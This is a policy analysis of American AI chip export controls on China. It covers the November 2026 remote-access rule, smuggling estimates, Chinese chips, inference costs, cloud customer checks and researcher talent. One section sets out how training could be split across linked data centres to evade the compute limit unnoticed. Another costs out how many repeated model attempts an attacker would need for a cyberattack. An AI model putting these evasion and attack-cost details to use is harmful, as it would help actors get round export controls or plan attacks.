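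In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on sales to China. Until then, BIS by default refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS now considers each application separately if the chip falls below set limits on computing power and memory speed (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips, and the buyer has to prevent unauthorised people from using them remotely.

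*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would allow up to 900,000 H200s. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, that many chips would increase China's total AI computing power by nearly half from its level at the end of 2025. Sales could be lower because BIS can refuse any application, but the paper expresses doubt that BIS has the staff or the legal reach inside China to enforce the conditions.

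The January rule applied only to exports from the United States to users in China. BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for Chinese companies elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. The 2023 rules banned exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included renting out the chips' computing power.

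A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and others under an American arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip power in American export rules. A data centre's owner also needs a licence if it starts serving these customers above the limit with chips it already has. Existing operators that want to continue have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS has given the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA.

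The rule works mainly through the chip sellers. A seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also applies if, for example, a data centre rents chips to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

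Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. American companies are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

Chinese companies can still lawfully rent less than the limit, apply for a licence or use a data centre inside the United States, which the rule does not cover because chips installed there have not been exported. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because American authorities could watch such a data centre more easily than one in Malaysia.

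The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already covered a data centre that sold more than half its computing power to Chinese companies.

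### What 12 million TPP can train

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exceeding the limit therefore takes 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives the same limit as a speed, 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. No training run keeps its chips busy all the time. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, a run of *C* FLOP takes

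*t* = *C* / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) = *C* / (3 × 10¹⁷)

seconds.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the 12 million TPP limit | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 year | 3,200 |
| Largest Chinese runs by October 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | 6,500 |
| Threshold in China's draft export rules | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years | 33,000 |
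| Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years | 163,000 |

Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could cut these times by up to half. However, 40% of peak may be optimistic, since DeepSeek's published figures imply that V3's chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak even with 8-bit numbers.

A developer also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that developers spend most of their R&D compute budget on work other than the final training run. A company that used its whole allowance for one run would have no compute left to test ideas for the next.

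The limit therefore rules out a frontier training run but not a model like DeepSeek-V3. It will also allow more capable models each year, because it is fixed while algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, then in 23 months a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 did. A company could then train it in four months without exceeding the limit.

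The limit is already stricter than that of its predecessor, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each customer import more than twice as much (26.9 million TPP a year) without a licence. The new rule also seems to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so two of them could not each rent 700 H100s there.

### How much smuggling matters

Chips smuggled into China evade controls on sales and rental. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses indictments and investigative reporting to count the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total, including undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power.

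Other evidence also suggests that smuggling is widespread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though such claims are unreliable. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times found that smugglers sold $1 billion of Nvidia chips, including B200s, in China in three months.

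Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of enforcement, but ending it would gain less time than one might expect from the numbers. Losing a third of its compute would set China back by a month and a half, if we apply the lag formula from the section on open-weight models with the same growth rates. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100s, China would lose more compute, but the extra delay would still be only about three months.

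By the same formula, chip controls would have to cut a follower's compute by a factor of about 25 to add a full year to the lag. But the formula treats all Chinese developers as one, and a company that relied mostly on smuggled chips would suffer much more than the average.

### How good are Chinese chips?

Chinese developers can also turn to domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre (*Our latest work*). Huawei has other customers and sites, so this figure doesn't show how China's total computing capacity compares with that of the United States.

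Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies restrictions on chipmaking equipment and poor software as the two main obstacles for Chinese chips. Developers find the software unstable and badly documented, so they prefer Western chips when they can get them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably also limits output, because a factory that can make enough processors still can't finish them without memory.

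In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training their large models. Z.ai did train an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters.

There are two important exceptions. In 2025, Huawei trained its language model Pangu Ultra on its own chips, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts that run at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the size of the largest Chinese runs on any hardware. In June 2026, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has over a trillion parameters. Meituan says it pre-trained the model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Feedbagel's *China trains trillion-parameter AI model on domestic chips, challenging Nvidia's training monopoly*.

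Meituan's claim comes from the company alone, but Huawei's run shows that Chinese chips can train a large model. The remaining questions are how many chips China can make and how much time engineers lose to faults. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

### Are the controls slowing Chinese developers?

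Grok 4, released by the American company xAI in July 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as the largest Chinese training runs in the Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. Both the American and Chinese estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's database also includes a rough estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, an older model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Grok 4 may also be unusual among American models, because Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is only 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

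In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Despite these large differences, Chinese models lag the leading Western ones by only a short time. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, observes that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap despite their shortage of compute. It attributes this to China's practice of publishing models, which lets developers build on each other's work. Some readers may conclude that the controls have failed.

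The lag formula suggests that a short lag is compatible with a large shortage of compute. A follower with a third of the leader's compute (the comparison with GPT-5) should trail by about four months, and one with a twenty-fifth (the comparison with Grok 4) by about a year. The measured average of seven months lies between the two, and the lag has varied from four to 14 months since 2023. Published research and distillation may have shortened the lag further.

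The November rule could lengthen it. The rule will most affect companies that rent chips abroad, and Triolo named Moonshot and Alibaba as two that rely heavily on overseas Nvidia chips. The best information so far is in the Reuters report in The Business Times that also covered the safeguards against distillation.

| Company | Expected without the new limits | Forecast by people familiar with the company | Condition |
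|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | A major release about every six months | An interval of 12 months or longer; Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027 | It loses all access to overseas computing power |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later | The new restrictions delay its training |

These are all forecasts by unnamed insiders, not delays the rule has already caused. Moonshot's forecast is also a worst case, because the company could keep renting below the limit and BIS could grant some licences. Insiders may also exaggerate the harm, hoping Washington will soften the rule.

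Still, the forecast is plausible for Moonshot. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace K4 would be due in January 2027, and a mid-2027 release would be about six months late. In the lag formula, a company falls six months further behind if it loses four-fifths of its compute. A loss that large is plausible because Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, and Reuters's source said that capacity in China could not make up the difference.

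Some effects appeared within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times. The Information reported that Moonshot had given up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has also been looking for computing power in Europe. The 12 million TPP limit applies there too, but European data centres can still buy chips without the new licences required for the four Southeast Asian countries.

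### Could training across many sites escape the limit?

If a company is allowed to rent only 750 H100s at one data centre, it could try renting 750 at each of ten, but training a single model across all ten would be difficult.

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their changes before the next step, which may come a few seconds later. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange means sending 140 gigabytes. This takes 19 minutes over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, so the chips would be idle almost all the time.

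Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo. Every site starts from the same weights *θ* and trains on its own for several hundred steps, which gives site *k* its own version *θₖ*. The sites then share only the total change, and the new common weights are

*θ*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *θ* + *η* × (1/*K*) Σₖ(*θₖ* − *θ*)

where *K* is the number of sites and *η* sets how far to move. (The real method also takes earlier changes into account.) In the original tests, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models were tiny by current standards.

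The largest training run over the public internet with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Its participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest Chinese runs used about 40 times as much compute, and Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much. Large companies have done far bigger runs across several of their own sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres in 2023, but Google had fast private connections between them.

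A Chinese developer could use a smaller network than Gemini Ultra's. Ten sites just below the limit could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 77 days if the slow connections between them caused no delay. At $2 an hour for each H100, the rent would be about $28 million. Each site would have about 60 terabytes of chip memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so even Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would just about fit. In practice, the slow connections would make the run take longer, and nobody has shown publicly that DiLoCo works well at this size over ordinary connections.

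The November rule addresses this tactic by counting "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share work as a single system, even if the links between them are only digital. A Chinese company that split one training run across ten data centres would almost certainly still exceed the limit.

A run split this way might go unnoticed, because each operator would see a medium-sized customer that occasionally transferred large files and might not know about the other nine sites. The rule relies on ownership checks, so a developer would have to act through several companies with no visible connection to it. A well-known company like Moonshot would risk being added to the Entity List if it did that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be harder to hide, because finishing it in the same time would take 50 sites.

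Distributed training therefore makes the limit easier to break secretly, mostly for runs well below the frontier. The rule also applies only to companies from certain countries. A criminal group could set up a company elsewhere and rent as much computing power as it could pay for, so its main obstacle to training a large model is price rather than American export law.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

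Critics argue that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips, and that this will eventually end American influence over the supply. Some evidence supports this. Reuters's source said Moonshot planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but thinks the change could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to restrictions over time.

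But the controls are only one reason for China's effort to make its own AI chips. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. It would probably have kept paying for domestic chips even if Nvidia had been free to sell there. Nobody can observe how far Huawei would have got in that case, so any estimate of how much the controls affected Huawei's progress is a guess.

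The critics' argument is also stronger against controls on Nvidia's chips than against controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei more customers, who fund better software and expose faults sooner. Blocking the machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. When factories can't make enough chips, extra demand mostly raises prices and lengthens waiting lists, at least until China can make the missing equipment itself.

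Selling H200s to China would reduce demand for Huawei's chips, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power immediately. Since the shortage of Chinese chips seems to come mainly from manufacturing, refusing to sell H200s probably delays Chinese developers more in the next year or two than it helps Huawei. That could change if Chinese factories solved their problems with equipment and memory.

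They would then still have to catch up with a growing global supply. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese production grew at the same rate, China would have many more chips each year, but its share of the total would stay the same. Chinese developers could use those chips to reach today's frontier, so the controls would fail if they were meant to deny China that capability permanently. But the developers would remain behind whoever had the larger share.

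## Does running a model still take scarce computing power once its weights have spread?

Chip controls restrict who can train a frontier model. Someone who downloads or steals the weights skips the training but still needs hardware to run the model. One or two servers are enough for a few users, and a small company or a criminal group can afford to rent them. Running the same model for 100,000 users at once takes thousands of chips.

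### What inference needs

To run a model at full speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory close to its processors. It also needs memory for the text the model is working on. It keeps intermediate results for each token of that text in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each request has its own cache, so the memory needed grows with the number of users and the length of their texts.

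Producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter used. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters unused for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro divides much of its network into 384 "experts" and uses six for each token, according to Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. About 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time, so a token takes roughly 98 billion operations instead of 3.2 trillion. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory. Kimi K3 activates more parameters, about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to DigitalOcean.

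For a small user, reading the weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model without experts that runs on one chip and handles short texts. The time per token is

*t* = max(*pN*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*)

where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the speed at which the chip reads memory, *b* the number of requests it handles together and *C* its operations per second. The first term is the time spent reading the weights and the second is the time spent on arithmetic.

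The chip reads the weights once for a whole batch of requests, so extra requests add almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. This happens at a batch size of *b* = *pC*/2*B*, where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* is operations per second and *B* is bytes read per second. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it reaches that point at about 200 requests. A lone user therefore pays for a chip that is mostly waiting for data, while a company with many customers can spread the same rent over hundreds of requests.

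### What fits on one server

The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, occupy 1,000 GB. A standard server holds eight H200s with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total, so the model barely fits, with 128 GB left for the working context and everything else.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a real model of nearly that size, takes up about 890 GB, and Nvidia publishes instructions for running it on one such server. Kimi K3 needs two such servers. *Kimi-K3* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, estimates that it requires at least 1,680 GB.

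GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3* advertises an H200 to rent for $2.60 an hour, while the cloud company Nebius raised its price from $4.50 to $5.40 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At these prices, renting eight costs between $21 and $43 an hour. Buying a server with eight H200s in China cost 5.45 million yuan in September, according to SMM's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions*. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $780,000, or two years' rent at Nebius's price. American export controls may make the price higher in China than elsewhere.

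### From one user to 100,000 agents

In late July 2026, a user running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s posted speed measurements on Hugging Face. The model produced 16.8 tokens a second with a single request, and 146.9 a second in total with 54 requests at once, or 2.7 for each. These figures come from one user, who expects newer chips to be substantially faster, but they allow a rough estimate of what it costs to run the model independently of commercial providers.

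The table assumes that every 16 chips serve either one user or 50 agents (copies of the model that each work on a task independently). The last column uses GMI Cloud's listed API price of $15 per million output tokens and leaves out the charge for input tokens.

| Use | H200s | Rent per hour | Rent for a year without a break | Same output through an API for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 16 | $42–86 | $360,000–760,000 | $8,000 |
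| 100 agents | 32 | $83–173 | $0.7–1.5 million | $130,000 |
| 100,000 agents | 32,000 | $83,000–173,000 | $0.7–1.5 billion | $130 million |

A lone user of the rented servers would wait more than 16 hours for a million tokens and pay $690 to $1,430 for them, while an API customer would pay $15. The API is so much cheaper mainly because its provider serves many customers from the same chips. But the provider can refuse a request or close an account. A group that wants to avoid that can run its own copy of Kimi K3 for $30,000 to $63,000 a month, which most individuals couldn't afford but a successful ransomware gang could.

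The estimate for 100,000 agents is probably too high, since a company at that scale would tune its system far better. If the API price covers the provider's costs, several thousand H200s would be enough. Even so, the operator would need a large data centre and over $100 million a year.

A state could find those 32,000 chips, which are less than 2% of the roughly two million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply China has. Serving a whole population is harder. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Moonshot would probably have to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to offer K3 to millions of monthly users, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). He argued that denying Chinese companies the best hardware reduces their ability to serve the global public directly. Moonshot's pause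 in new subscriptions supports his argument, and many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. But anyone outside China with enough chips can serve K3, so export controls limit Moonshot's business more than they limit the use of its model.

### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

A small group can run a model, but it can't make the model think for as long or try as many times as a large company can. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a rough measure of capability that adds the two kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale:

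capability ≈ *a* log *T* + *b* log *I*

where *T* is training compute, *I* is the compute used for inference, and *a* and *b* are weights. The paper calls this measure imperfect. If it is about right, every tenfold increase in inference spending adds the same amount of capability. Going from $10 to $1,000 per task then buys two steps, which a small group can afford. Two more steps cost $100,000 per task.

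*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference with longer reasoning or repeated sampling. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The trade would suit an actor that can't do a large training run, but it would need the extra inference compute for every task.

Repeated attempts are easier to put numbers on. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

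1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. AISI estimated that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, though K3 may cost more to run. If the success rate were one in 1,000, the attacker would need about 2,300 attempts, costing about $106,000. If it were one in 100,000, the cost would be about $10.6 million.

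Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Repetition also helps less than the formula suggests if the model keeps failing for the same reason, or if each failure alerts the defenders. It helps most when attackers can check results automatically and privately, for example by testing an exploit on their own copy of a program. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for roughly $1,000, about what Nebius charges to rent an eight-H200 server for a day.

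Long reasoning also uses up memory. Reasoning models push the working context from about 1,000 tokens towards 100,000 or even a million, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), and the main bottleneck becomes moving data instead of calculating. The 16-chip installation of Kimi K3 had room for only about 309,000 tokens of context across all its requests, so it could serve 50 agents with short texts but only three with 100,000 tokens each. Adding chips would increase this capacity more than proportionally, because each chip would hold a smaller part of the weights and have more memory free for context.

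### How quickly the hardware requirement falls

Compression has already cut the memory needed for Kimi K3's weights by about a factor of four. They are a 1.56 TB download, but would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter. DigitalOcean notes that most models are trained at 16 bits and lose some ability when compressed to 4, whereas Moonshot trained K3 with the 4-bit format in mind. Further compression can't save much more, since going from 4 bits to 2 only halves the size and usually damages the model.

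People willing to wait can also use cheap memory instead of fast memory. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes running K3 on an old two-processor server with 16 channels of ordinary memory and a graphics card to help. This memory delivers at most about 410 GB a second. The server would have to read about 52 GB of active parameters for each token, which limits it to around eight tokens a second, and the real speed would be lower. That is far too slow for a business, but one person could get several hundred thousand tokens a day.

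Better small models lower the requirement further. If models that fit on a gaming graphics card stay about a year behind the frontier, one of them should match K3's general ability by the middle of 2027. Running a model that capable would then no longer require the two rented servers.

Computing power became more expensive to rent in 2026, even as tasks required less of it. Rents for H200 chips rose by 160% after January, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At the new prices, a task was cheaper than in January only if it needed less than about 40% as much H200 time. Higher rents hurt a company that serves millions of people much more than someone who needs one server for a weekend.

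### What cloud providers can check

Most people who need 16 H200 chips for a month will rent them, which gives the cloud company a chance to identify them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that heavy demand for inference could push users towards large clouds and so make customer checks more effective. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that clouds should verify their customers' identities and report them to federal authorities, because Chinese entities had used restricted chips through the cloud undetected.

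American law requires little of this. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a summary based on a March 2025 copy, still listed the rule as unfinished. A House bill drafted in January 2026, U.S. Congress' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would create a similar duty, which suggests the Commerce rule had not taken effect. The bill is meant to find foreign entities that train models in American data centres, not people who only run a downloaded model.

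The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported to gain authority over remote access, was still moving through Congress in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds that the Senate version covers customers who rent bare machines but misses those who train on a managed platform, where the cloud company runs the software for them. The same gap would probably leave out customers who use a model the cloud company hosts.

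The November 2026 export rule requires suppliers to check whether a foreign data centre's customers come from China or another listed country. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the 32 H200s in the example with 100 agents are only 4% of the rule's limit, and the rule does not cover a criminal group from an unlisted country.

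Mandatory reporting of large rentals would have a similar weakness. A threshold of 1,000 chips would reveal an operation with 100,000 agents but miss one with 100. Lowering it to 16 chips would give authorities reports on a great many ordinary businesses. Malaysia will also make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but those figures don't show what any customer is running.

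Ansari points out that the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a revoked American executive order apply to training but not to inference. Inference is also harder to check, because a training customer is usually a large, identifiable company that books many chips for weeks, while a hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, often from other programs. Examining each request would also intrude much further on users' privacy.

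A government could instead forbid cloud companies to host particular models. The United States doesn't appear to have such a general rule, despite the debate about Chinese models that followed Kimi K3. If every cloud company obeyed such a ban, a small user of Kimi K3 would lose the $15 API and have to pay roughly 50 to 100 times as much per token on rented machines. That would deter casual misuse, but a determined group could still rent the machines, because cloud companies that supply bare hardware don't normally inspect what their customers run on it.

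None of these measures cover privately owned servers, and a ban in one country doesn't cover cloud services in other countries. Customers can also use false identities. In February, Anthropic disclosed 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Customer checks work best against people who need a lot of computing power quickly and have no time to buy their own servers.

### Can governments contain inference?

Barnett argues that containing inference is far harder than containing training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to gather even small clusters into monitored data centres. They would then have to detect forbidden work on those chips or verify that the chips ran only approved models. For this reason, and because deletion is hard to verify, he wants governments to stop such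 a model from being trained.

The hardware figures support him. Kimi K3 needs 16 H200s, or about 24 of the older H100s, which have less memory. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have diverted the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, enough to run tens of thousands of copies. So any control that depends on finding every cluster of two or three servers has already failed for this model.

Ansari is more hopeful about controls applied when models are run. He rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that 15 already rely on technology that a major provider uses commercially. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. But the ratings assume a commercial provider. Ansari lists models on private hardware as a limitation of his findings, and these cases matter most once weights have spread. He also concludes that none of the 20 methods is adequate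 against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

His analysis is more useful for models run in the cloud. Retraining a downloaded model can remove its built-in safeguards but doesn't affect controls outside the model, so a cloud provider can still close the account or cut the connection. These controls protect against customers with modest skills as long as the provider cooperates.

Barnett accepts that inference might be easier to contain if a model became dangerous only after very heavy reasoning, because that reasoning might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitored. This could apply to automated AI research, where an actor would want thousands of agents working for months. It would apply much less to a pathogen design or software exploit that the model can produce in a few hours on one server, and as models improve, more tasks that once needed a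 large cluster will need only a server.

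## Do scarce researchers and unpublished know-how slow others down?

Someone who only wants to run a model can download one, but a developer that wants to train its own needs people who know how. Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that this knowledge is already widespread, which is true of the knowledge needed to train a good model. Fewer people know how to train one of the best models, but well-funded newcomers have found enough of them to get close to the frontier within about three years.

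### What developers publish

DeepSeek has published V3's design and the main stages of its training. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models. Most developers share much less. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies that publish their models' weights withhold the training data, the software that prepares it and the training code. Closed developers disclose even less. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the training code, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems.

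| Ingredient | What a newcomer can find in public | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Full designs of open-weight models | Recent changes in closed models |
| Pre-training data | Cleaned collections of web text, such as UltraFineWeb | The exact mix of sources, the filters and any purchased text |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its good attempts | The general methods | Most of the practice tasks and the programs that grade them (together called environments) |
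| Running a large cluster | Some software and descriptions of the hardware | How to keep thousands of chips working on one run when parts fail |
| Experiments | Many of the ideas that worked | Most of the ideas that failed |

OLMo shows that a public recipe can produce a strong small model, but one still clearly behind the best. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI calls the two comparable on several benchmarks and credits the careful selection of training data. That assessment is generous, given that OLMo 3 scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest while the other models in Stanford's comparison scored between 91% and 96%.

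### Why know-how moves with people

Many new AI techniques can be developed with little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the inventions behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speed and price in DeepSeek's report, 10²¹ FLOP would cost about $1,600.

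Finding out which ideas still work in a large model is far more expensive. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint at larger sizes. Suppose a convincing test takes 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $160,000, and one idea in 20 passes. A laboratory then spends about $3.2 million for each idea it can use. An engineer who remembers which idea passed can save their next employer about $3 million without copying any files.

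Some of the knowledge is hard to write down. A. Q. Khan's centrifuge plans came without the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials, and AI laboratories have a similar problem even among their own staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers had access to its code and documents, but several teams still held office hours to help them get their experiments working. An outsider working only from a published paper does not have that help.

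### How many people it takes

Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing frontier AI. Counting only the technical staff of frontier companies gives thousands, while counting every software engineer and chip-company employee gives tens of millions.

A single laboratory needs few researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, 148 of them in research and engineering. If the pool of qualified researchers contains 20,000 people, a country needs less than 1% of it to staff a laboratory like DeepSeek. That number is no obstacle for a large state, though a small criminal group would struggle to recruit so many specialists.

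China can also train its own researchers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used a catalogue of research papers to trace the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had a link to an American institution, which for 31 of them had lasted just one year.

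The same researchers repeated the exercise for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek published V4. The company's papers now had 356 authors, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had done so, which suggests that foreign experience is more common in the core team than among the rest. The 80 researchers with American links also averaged the most citations, at 4,108 each.

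However, the catalogue seems to merge the records of people who share a name. The 2025 study lists DeepSeek authors with current posts at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which people training language models are unlikely to hold. Merged records contain extra affiliations and citations, which would exaggerate both the foreign experience of DeepSeek's staff and the apparent link between that experience and success. The share of home-trained researchers is therefore probably higher than reported, which strengthens the study's main finding.

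### Who stays in the United States

Chinese-born researchers are also a large part of America's AI research workforce. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

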